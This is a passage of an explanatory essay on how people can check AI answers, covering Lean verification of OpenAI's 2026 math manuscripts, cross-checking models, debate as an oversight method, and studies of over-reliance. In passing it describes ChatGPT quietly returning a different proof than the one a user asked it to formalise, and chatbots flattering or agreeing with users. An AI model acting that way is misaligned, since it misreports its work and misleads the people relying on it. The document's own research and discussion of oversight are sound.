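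Checking a mathematical proof by hand can take far longer than an AI system takes to find it, even though a proof displays the reasons for its conclusion. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, so the whole collection took roughly 1,100 hours, or a month and a half. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians typically need months or even years to review one major result.

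### What a formal proof establishes

OpenAI supplied many of the results with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check it. The author states a theorem and then writes a proof, in which each step must follow from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. A small program called the kernel checks the proof and rejects it if any step fails, no matter who wrote it or how convincing it sounds. An author can leave a gap by typing "sorry", or can add an axiom that assumes the hard part, but a short command reveals both.

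Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted 300 main results with Lean proofs out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), citing The Economist, reports that only 127 papers had such code. A reader who cares about one paper should look for its code rather than rely on either total.

The total had fallen from 722 to 719 because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the three came from a group of papers without Lean proofs. A complete Lean proof of the same argument could not have contained the error, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the step.

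Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. That brings the total to 17 of 722, or about 2.4%. This counts only problems noticed in the first few days, so it is a minimum, not an error rate. OpenAI had warned that results without a Lean proof could contain problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

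#### Reading the formal statement

A Lean proof establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms. Someone still has to check that the formal statement is the one people care about. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. If someone translating it into Lean leaves out "positive", the formal statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean will accept a short disproof. That disproof is valid but has no bearing on Fermat's theorem. A proof is also worthless if the theorem's assumptions contradict one another, because then any conclusion follows from them.

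So someone who knows both Lean and the field has to compare the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, with the original problem. This is usually much less work than reading the proof. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the released formal statements matched the original problems.

Lean doesn't check who deserves the credit either. OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, and experts complained to Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

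#### When the paper and the code contain different proofs

Even when the formal statement is right, the proof in Lean may not be the proof in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a theorem from school algebra, that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of it, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This can't be right, since at x = 0 it equals −1, while the polynomial equals 1. The user asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem was true and Lean accepted the proof, but the argument the user had submitted was still wrong.

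Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result. The result, announced in September 2026, is that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can have solutions that break down after a finite time. One lemma in the paper controls the derivatives of a function by using four more derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code uses five, so it proves less, and its argument is somewhat different. The code therefore gives no assurance that the lemma is correct as printed. The researchers claim that the paper's proof needs the same peer review as any other, not that it is wrong.

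How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from the result. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If Hansen is right, someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the code. A mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative lemma in her own work still has to check the lemma's proof herself.

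Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could faithfully translate all mathematical prose into Lean, because resolving the ambiguities in such prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This seems less worrying in practice than it sounds, because the result covers all possible texts, and they could still compare one lemma with one piece of code.

These methods work only if the developer publishes the proof. In late October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles, is mathematically sound. According to the Hindustan Times, the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Nobody else can check the proof until they release it.

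### Running the code or doing the experiment

Few questions outside mathematics have formal proofs, but a user can often try the answer out. For example, a user can check whether a program gives the right output for a given input without understanding how it works.

A program that works on every input a user tries can still fail on others. Suppose a chatbot writes a program that counts every year divisible by four as a leap year. A user could test every year from 1901 to 2099 without finding a mistake, and the program would still be wrong about 2100, which is divisible by four but isn't a leap year.

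Chatbots often write the tests along with the program, so a misunderstanding of the task can get into both. If the user wanted to count working days and the chatbot counted Saturday as one, the program will pass the chatbot's tests. She would do better to work out a few results by hand and check whether the program reproduces them.

Experiments have the same limitation. If a chatbot says a car is stalling because of its carburetor, the owner can have the carburetor rebuilt and see whether the stalling stops. But if the car stalls only after rain, a dry week without trouble is hardly evidence that the chatbot was right. Other experiments are too dangerous to try, such as eating a mushroom to find out whether it is poisonous.

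### Opening the cited source

A user who can't test an answer can look for support in something the system didn't write. If the system has cited a source, she first has to check that it exists, because some lawyers have filed briefs with invented cases. If the source is real, she then has to read it, because the chatbot may have described it inaccurately, as Roy often found with his Québec news.

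Suppose the system is right on 80% of questions like hers. She can find a supporting source for 90% of its right answers, but also for 20% of its wrong ones, because published sources contain mistakes too. Out of 1,000 answers, she will find support for 720 right ones and 40 wrong ones. Finding a source therefore raises the probability that an answer is right from 80% to 720/760, or about 95%. She will find no support for 80 right answers and 160 wrong ones, so if her search fails, the probability drops to 80/240, or about 33%. A failed search changes the probability much more than a successful one, so she shouldn't dismiss it as bad luck.

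In this example she searched for the source herself. A source chosen by the system is weaker evidence, because a system that searches the web for support can often find some even when its answer is wrong. If it could supply a real supporting source for 60% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones, opening the source and finding the claim there would raise the probability that the answer is right to only 86%.

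A genuine source can also be wrong for the case. The woman with her father's will could open the Wills Act 1837 and read that a will needs two witnesses. The Act doesn't extend to Scotland, but she would learn that from the text only if she read as far as section 35.

### Asking a second system

Putting the question to another chatbot takes a few seconds. How much she learns from its agreement depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose that systems A and B are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. Out of 1,000 questions:

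| | Errors independent | B wrong on 60% of the questions A gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| They disagree | 180 | 80 |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

If the errors are independent, agreement between the systems cuts the chance of a mistake from 10% to 1.2%, and comparing their answers exposes 90 of A's 100 mistakes. If B makes 60 of the same mistakes as A, agreement cuts the chance only to 6.5%, and comparison exposes only 40. In both cases, when the systems disagree, each is right half the time, so she still has to look elsewhere for the answer.

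Real models share many of their mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. (The 60% in the table is a different measure, how often B is wrong when A is.) The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but comparing their answers will be less help in finding those that remain.

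A second system is more useful if the user asks it to point to a specific mistake she can check. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's own models, whether the Navier–Stokes lemma matched its Lean version. In under four minutes, it reported the extra derivative and gave the lines of code where it occurred. Its verdict alone would have been weak evidence, because the researchers had told it they suspected a mismatch and models tend to agree with their users. But anyone who knows Lean can check the report by reading those lines, where the number five appears.

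#### Two systems that argue opposite sides

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than either system. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. A debater with a false answer has to make a false claim somewhere, and once the opponent points it out, the judge has to settle only that claim rather than the whole question.

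Several experiments have tested debate as a way to check answers, using a reading task. The debaters have read a long story, and the judge, who hasn't, must choose between two answers to a question about it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used people as debaters. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after talking to a single expert who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate.

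Khan and colleagues also found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive, even though Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods for making models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, and the side with the right answer seems to gain more from it. The debaters could also quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so they could check part of each argument directly.

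Debate has not always helped. Parrish and colleagues gave people one written argument for each answer in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), and accuracy did not improve. A follow-up that added rebuttals did no better. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues used weaker models to judge debates between stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Debate worked better than a single adviser assigned a side at random. But it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On other tasks, including mathematics and logic, the results were mixed.

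This suggests that debate works best when one side can point to a passage that settles the matter. A user with a difficult question often has only a long chain of reasoning from each side. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater can build an argument so long that both sides know it probably contains a mistake but neither can find it. The judge then has no specific point to rule on.

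### Asking a human expert

Lean may be a stronger check than any mathematician, but for a question about a will or a mole, the strongest check available is often a person. A solicitor will ask where the father lived, and a dermatologist can look at the skin around the mole. They gather evidence the system didn't have, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. They lose some of this advantage if they see the system's answer first or consult a similar system themselves. A client can ask whether they have done either.

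An answer can be wrong even if an expert approves it. In February 2026, OpenAI published its model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success* reports that experts thought at least five of the attempts were probably correct, but that one attempt that had first looked correct turned out to be wrong.

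Experts may also decline to check an answer. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports mathematicians' reactions to the October manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, and would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. By contrast, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

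Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. This is a reasonable forecast about the collection, but it isn't a check of any particular paper. A reader who wants to rely on a paper needs to know whether an expert has read it. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, out of roughly 4,000 attempted, because successes alone don't show how reliable the model is.

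A reader can establish that a theorem is true without knowing why it is true. According to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, OpenAI's outside advisers called the release the beginning of the process of human understanding, not its completion. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in these papers could use them to do all sorts of new things. Lean can't provide that understanding, but someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true can do without it.

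### How much a check is worth

Checks take time and money, so nobody should check everything. Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, acting on a wrong answer would cost the user £10,000, and a check catches 80% of errors. Without the check, she would lose £500 on average (0.05 × £10,000). The check prevents 80% of that loss, so it is worth up to £400. She should pay a solicitor £250 for this check, but not £600.

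This assumes that she can avoid the whole loss once she catches the error, and that the check never rejects a right answer. If it rejected one right answer in ten, and each false alarm cost her £200 in delay, the check would be worth £19 less.

A second check is worth much less than the first. Once the first has found nothing, the chance that the answer is wrong is only about 1%. Another check that also catches 80% of errors is then worth a little over £80, or less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. A user who has already asked one chatbot to confirm the answer will usually gain more by reading the statute than by asking a similar chatbot.

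### Where there is no independent test

To calculate what a check is worth, the user needs some idea of how many errors it catches. On some subjects she has no way to find out. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls these subjects cognitive islands in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020). A subject is an island if it takes expertise to recognise an expert in it. This happens when non-experts have no test for expertise in the subject, and the subject isn't linked to another where they do have one.

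Anyone can check a car repair by seeing whether the car still stalls. A layperson can't tell a good proof in number theory from a bad one, but the subject is linked to others that have tests. Engineers use number theory to encrypt messages, and proofs can now be checked with Lean, a software tool. Moral and artistic judgement are more likely to be impossible for outsiders to check, because a person who lacks good judgement can't easily see who has it.

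Nguyen argues that people on an island still have some means of finding experts, so looking for advice there is not pointless. But he warns of what he calls a runaway echo chamber. Someone with poor judgement is likely to choose a bad adviser. The adviser's views then reinforce the errors that led to the choice, so the next choice may be worse.

Chatbots seem likely to make it easier to mistake agreement for good advice. Suppose a manager who is too harsh with his staff asks three chatbots how to treat a late employee, and keeps using the one whose advice seems sensible to him. That is probably the one that agrees with him. If its developer trained it on users' approval, it may agree with him more than any human adviser would, and he will become more confident that harshness is good management.

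He can still test whether the advice is consistent by starting a new conversation, describing the same incident as if he were the employee, and asking who was in the wrong. If the chatbot sides with whoever is asking, its verdict isn't much use to either of them. If it gives the same verdict both times, its advice is consistent but may still be wrong.

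## How people rely too much or too little, and what helps

These checks help only the people who make them. In April 2026 the security company F-Secure (2026) asked people how often they check what chatbots tell them. 29.9% said regularly, 34.6% only sometimes and 35.5% rarely or never, though 89.5% considered checking fully or mostly their own responsibility. Clear Spark Digital's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026) describes a survey of 2,127 American adults in the same month, which found that 78.5% had made a real-life decision based on information from AI and that only 17% consistently check the answers. A survey by the firm Eight Oh Two, summarised by Voronoi, seems more reassuring, because 85% of AI users said they double-check at least sometimes.

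The results differ partly because the companies used different cutoffs for how often people check. If F-Secure had also counted everyone who checks "sometimes", its figure would have been 64.5%. All three surveys also used self-reports, and they measured how often people check answers but not which ones. Someone who checks one answer in ten may be relying on AI well if that answer is the one about a drug dose.

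In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Some checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the particular answer.

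Yazan and colleagues count the people who always checked as underrelying, because these people wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot. That seems harsh, since this chatbot was wrong half the time, and checking a right answer takes time but doesn't mean rejecting it. It is more worrying that neither group's checking depended on the answer.

### An assistant that is secretly right or wrong

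To find out whether people can tell good advice from bad, researchers have to control when the advice is right. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this in three experiments with 1,372 participants. Everyone tried to solve seven problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. In a well-known example of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

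Participants could consult an assistant that ran on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It added a short explanation either way.

Study 1 took place in a laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no assistant. The rest consulted the assistant on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

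People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the problems. People with access to it solved 71.0% of the problems where it would give the right answer and 31.5% of those where it would give a wrong one. These figures include problems they never asked it about. Access raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and their confidence did not fall significantly when they happened to get more wrong answers.

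Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking about the whole, as when using a calculator. Of the cases across the three experiments in which people consulted an assistant that was wrong, they classify 73.2% as surrender.

That figure probably overstates the assistant's influence, because someone who would have said 10p anyway, and then heard 10p from the assistant, counts as having surrendered. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. In Study 1, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all problems. People asked for advice on about 53% of them. If access made no difference on the rest, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the problems where they asked, which is still a large effect.

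In Study 2, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. Without the assistant, they solved 32.6% of the problems, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, those in a hurry solved 71.3% of the problems when the assistant was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. A good assistant can therefore make up for a lack of time, but people in a hurry are unlikely to recover from its mistakes.

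People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who enjoy thinking hard, or who did well on a short reasoning test, were less affected by wrong answers. These are correlations, so they don't show that lowering people's trust would make them better at spotting mistakes.

### How good the assistant has to be

Whether people in Study 1 would gain from an assistant depends on how often it is right. Let *p* be the share of its answers that are right, and suppose people go on consulting and following it as they did in the experiment. Their average accuracy would equal the 45.8% they managed alone when

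*p* × 71.0 + (1 − *p*) × 31.5 = 45.8

This gives *p* = 14.3 / 39.5, or about 36%. An assistant that was right more often than that would raise people's average accuracy. The assistant in the experiment was right about half the time, and people averaged about 51% with it, higher than without it.

Someone who copied every answer would neither gain nor lose accuracy if the assistant were as accurate as she was, at 45.8%. The participants did better because they rejected 20.2% of the assistant's wrong answers and only 7.3% of its right ones.

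Following an assistant most of the time isn't necessarily irrational, and Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal. But they found that people were bad at telling right advice from wrong. At the rates in Study 1, if participants asked for 1,000 answers and half were right, they would accept about 464 right answers and 399 wrong ones. Only 54% of the answers they accepted would be right, hardly better than the 50% they would get by accepting everything.

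The same people could also rely too little. If the assistant had been right 80% of the time, their behaviour in Study 1 would have given an average accuracy of about 63%, while copying every answer would have given 80%. They might consult a better assistant more often, but only if they could find out that it was better.

A person can rely on a tool responsibly without examining everything it produces. Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, argue that the user needs to be able to notice when it stops working. They imagine Saira, who is blind and wears an earpiece that names the objects in front of her. After a year she no longer thinks about the device. But if it is silent when she is standing in front of her kitchen table, she realises that something is wrong with it.

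Naeem and Hauser admit that this is harder when failures are rare, subtle or apparently random. It is also harder when the user and the assistant make the same mistake. Saira notices the failure because the device conflicts with something she knows. A person who is inclined to give the wrong answer of 10p to one of Shaw and Nave's problems has no such conflict to alert her if her assistant also says 10p.

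### Answering instead of admitting ignorance

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether advice from an AI makes people less willing to say they don't know an answer. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers had chosen questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

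In Study 1a, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask it declined 6%. The AI had failed to reply to about a tenth of the requests, so in Study 1b the researchers showed wrong answers saved from the model earlier. The share of questions people declined fell from 44% without the AI to 3% with these saved answers.

The later experiments added payments for some participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 3, a reminder of these terms appeared on screen at every question. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

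| | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the advice must have caused the difference. Some people must have given up answers they would have got right on their own, because the share of right answers fell by more than half when no money was involved. If the advice had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers, that share would have stayed at about 28%.

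But the experiments can't show how well people tell good advice from bad, because they included hardly any good advice. For the same reason, nobody can use them to calculate a break-even point or conclude that people would generally be better off without an AI. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the number of "I don't know" answers would drop as much if the advice were usually right.

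They also argue that the result can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, since the tool wasn't reliable. But the participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong. Three leading commercial models often answered the same questions correctly when Marcoccia and colleagues tested them, although all three failed on the hardest one. Someone used to such models could reasonably expect the advice to be worth following. And when no money was at stake, participants lost no more by answering wrongly than by leaving a question blank.

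In Study 2, a right answer earned as much as a wrong one lost, so answering made sense whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. People with both the AI and the payments reported an average confidence of 73.5%, so by their own estimate, answering usually made sense. Their mistake was overestimating their accuracy. Only 17% of their answers were right, which under the payment rule means an average loss of about 6.4 cents per question. People without the AI lost about 1.3 cents per question, so both groups would have done better to leave every question blank.

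### Rejecting good advice

Most research on advice between people finds that they rely on it too little. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people typically move only about a third of the way from their own opinion towards an adviser's, even when they would be more accurate if they went halfway. People can also rely too little on machines. Shaw and Nave cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In the 2015 experiments, people did this even when they had also seen the algorithm make better forecasts than a person.

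Becoming wary after a mistake can be reasonable. Suppose a user thinks that a new system is equally likely to be a good one, wrong 5% of the time, or a poor one, wrong 30% of the time. If its first answer is wrong, the chance that it is the poor one rises from 50% to 86% (0.30 / 0.35). But if the mistake comes after 59 right answers, she can still be almost certain that the system is the good one. Wariness is a mistake when one vivid failure outweighs a long record, or when the user drops the system for something worse. Even the poor system is right 70% of the time, which may be more often than she is right on her own.

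Other studies have found that people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, which Logg, Minson and Moore call algorithm appreciation in a 2019 paper mentioned by Shaw and Nave. The two findings are compatible, because people may expect a lot of a machine until they see it fail.

Shaw and Nave's Study 2 shows how the cost of avoiding an assistant depends on its quality. About a third of the participants, 170 of 485, used it once or never. Those of them with no time limit solved 51.5% of the problems. The people who used it more solved 80.0% when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, or about 50% on average, so avoiding the assistant cost nothing. With an assistant that was right 80% of the time, the same users would have averaged about 68%, and the people who avoided it would have fallen well behind. (People chose for themselves how much to use it, so the two groups may differ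 in other ways.)

### The Oxford trial of medical advice

Members of the public can also miss a right answer without deciding to reject it. In the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, the models nearly always named a relevant condition when given the full description of a medical situation, but people using them did so only about a third of the time. Participants also chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors wrote the ten situations and agreed on the best action for each. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used their usual sources, mostly search engines and health websites.

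The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as those with one, and were significantly better at naming a condition.

In the transcripts, the models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, well below their rate when given the full description. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the person's first message left out necessary information in 16 of them. In seven of those 16, the person supplied more later.

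The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The rest of the loss came after the model replied. If the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, and at most 34.5% of people then listed one, about half of the people shown a relevant condition didn't use it. The scoring didn't penalise wrong guesses, so a person who listed every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored about 69%, roughly double the participants' score.

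Underreliance only partly explains this result, though. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their selection was only slightly more accurate than the list they selected from. As in Shaw and Nave's experiments, their main weakness was in telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but here it led people to discard good advice rather than to accept bad advice as they did there.

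A few participants explained how they had decided. One said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back part of the description and used it to test the model's suggestions, which is a much better method.

Bean and colleagues collected these results between August and October 2024. Higher scores on medical exams wouldn't show that newer models help people more, because in the trial a model's score on exam questions about a condition was largely unrelated to how well people did when they used it. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their results for each situation didn't predict real people's results. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only with simulated patients would overestimate how much it helps.

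### What helps

In Shaw and Nave's Study 3, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. Their accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5% when the assistant was wrong, and from 68.5% to 81.0% when it was right.

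They also did much better on the problems where they had no assistant, solving 64.2% of them, compared with 42.4% in the other group. By the earlier calculation, an assistant would have to be right about 53% of the time to help them. So the money and feedback seem to have worked largely by making people think harder. The benefit would probably be smaller on problems they couldn't have solved however hard they thought.

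Shaw and Nave didn't test money and feedback separately, but Marcoccia and colleagues tested money alone. It made people ask the AI a little less often, from 5.27 to 4.53 times in six questions in Study 3. In all three studies, it raised the share of right answers among people with the AI by five to seven points, which still left them well below people without it. This suggests that feedback accounts for much of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's study, but doesn't prove it. The two teams used different tasks and payments, and concentrating harder doesn't help people answer some questions, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle.

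Feedback is scarce outside the laboratory. A person who asks a chatbot about her pension may not learn for twenty years whether the answer was right. But she can test the system on questions whose answers she can look up, and write down whether she believes each answer before checking it. This shows her how well she spots the system's mistakes.

Warnings are easy to add to every answer, but a warning that always appears carries no information about which answers are wrong. At best it makes people more suspicious of all of them. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them right. The first two rows below use the rates from Shaw and Nave's Study 3, and the third imagines a warning that makes people reject an extra 20% of all answers, right and wrong:

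| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No money, feedback or warning | 99 | 40 |
| Money and feedback | 62 | 85 |
| General warning (invented) | 259 | 80 |

With the warning, people catch nearly as many mistakes as they do with the money and feedback, but they reject about four times as many right answers. That may be acceptable if they then check those answers, and harmful if they guess instead. Real warnings may have less effect than this. The icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment, for example, hardly changed people's trust. A warning shown only on answers the system rates as uncertain could work better, if those are the answers that tend to be wrong.

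Telling people to search the web isn't a complete remedy. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted a second AI system were more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search were not. The study didn't assign people to these sources, so those who asked a second system may already have been better at such questions. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues, in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

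Another remedy is for users to answer the question themselves before seeing the AI's answer. They then have an independent opinion, and a disagreement can prompt them to check. But this works only if they and the system tend to make different mistakes. Shaw and Nave's assistant gave the same tempting wrong answers that people give. If every mistake people made without the assistant was the tempting one, agreement would have been slight evidence that the assistant was wrong, because their answers would have matched its answers on 54.2% of the problems it got wrong and only 45.8% of those it got right.

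In a trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion scored no higher than those who saw it first, so the trial doesn't show a clear benefit from answering first. The method is likely to be more useful to people who then investigate their disagreements with the AI than to people who only have to choose between the two answers.

The Oxford trial calls for a different remedy, because many participants gave the model too little information. Before opening the chatbot, a patient can write down all her symptoms, when they began and what medicines she takes. She can then ask what other information would help. If the model suggests several conditions, she can ask which symptom would distinguish them and check whether she has it. The trial didn't test these steps, but they address both points at which participants lost the right answer, when describing their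 symptoms and when choosing among the suggested conditions.

Knowing more about chatbots may help as well. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who did were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

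## What a user needs to understand about the system

A person can learn how developers train chatbots, which company makes which one, or that a particular model has no information about events after a certain month. Some of these facts are more useful than others to someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot's answer about her lease, and she could also spend the same time learning about leases.

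### The argument for learning limits

The claim that a user should mainly understand a system's limits, and need not learn the facts it holds, rests on this argument:

1. Nobody can hold more than a tiny part of the information that a large AI system holds.
2. If the system is already more reliable than a person on some kind of question, learning a few of the same facts will seldom let her improve on its answers.
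3. She can add things the system lacks: an awareness of where it tends to fail, the details of her case that it never received, and an idea of what the decision is for.
4. So if her time is limited and she wants to rely on the system well, she should spend most of it on those.

An earlier example shows how much the choice of what to learn can matter. A system answered 1,000 questions and made 50 mistakes, 41 of them on the 100 rare questions. A user who memorises the right answers to 100 questions picked at random can correct only five mistakes on average. Another user memorises no answers but knows that the system is weak on rare questions, so she looks up those 100. If her sources are right, she can correct 41 mistakes.

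The example assumes that the mistakes cluster and that she can recognise a rare question when she sees one. If the mistakes were spread evenly, 100 checks would find about five of them whichever answers she chose. So the argument works only if a system's mistakes follow a pattern that an outsider can recognise, as they often do. In the European Broadcasting Union's study, for instance, the assistants did far worse on fast-changing news than on settled facts.

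The argument also isn't meant for specialists. A tax lawyer who is more accurate than the system in her area of the law has good reason to keep studying that area.

### The competent outsider

Science teachers have faced a similar problem for decades, because no school can teach enough science for its pupils to judge the evidence on vaccines or climate change for themselves. In *Salvaging Science Literacy*, Noah Feinstein (2011) argued that schools mostly produce "marginal insiders", who have been taught concepts and techniques for years but can't do much with them. He wanted schools to produce "competent outsiders", who recognise when science bears on something they care about and can get what they need from people who know more.

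In *Science, Misinformation, and the Role of Education* (2022), Jonathan Osborne and Daniel Pimentel want pupils to ask whether a source has a conflict of interest, whether it has the relevant expertise and whether the experts agree. They also want pupils to learn how scientists reach agreement, since this explains why the agreement deserves weight.

Osborne and Pimentel's questions resemble Goldman's advice to novices, and they are harder to use on a chatbot for the reasons given earlier. They also help a pupil choose among sources. If a website about vaccines belongs to a company that sells an alternative remedy, she can find another. But a chatbot answers questions about vaccines, leases and carburetors, and it may be excellent on one subject and poor on another. Its user has to decide which questions to trust it with, so she needs to know its limits as well as who made it.

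Feinstein's contrast applies better to AI. A marginal insider has taken a course on neural networks and can explain what a parameter is, but doesn't know whether the assistant on her phone searches the web.

### Six limits

| Limit | What can go wrong | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the information | A law, price or officeholder has changed since training ended | Ask for a web search or open a current source |
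| Missing context | The answer fits the usual case but not hers | Ask which facts would change the answer, then supply them |
| Weak subjects | Mistakes are far more common on some topics, such as the law of a small country | Look for test results on that kind of question, or test a few answers |
| Answers without knowledge | The model makes up a plausible date, quotation or source | Look up any specific detail that matters |
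| The provider's instructions and interests | The answer leaves out a rival's product, or flatters the user | Find out who provides the assistant and what they gain, and ask elsewhere too |
| No stake in the outcome | The system loses nothing if the answer is wrong | Decide how sure she needs to be before acting |

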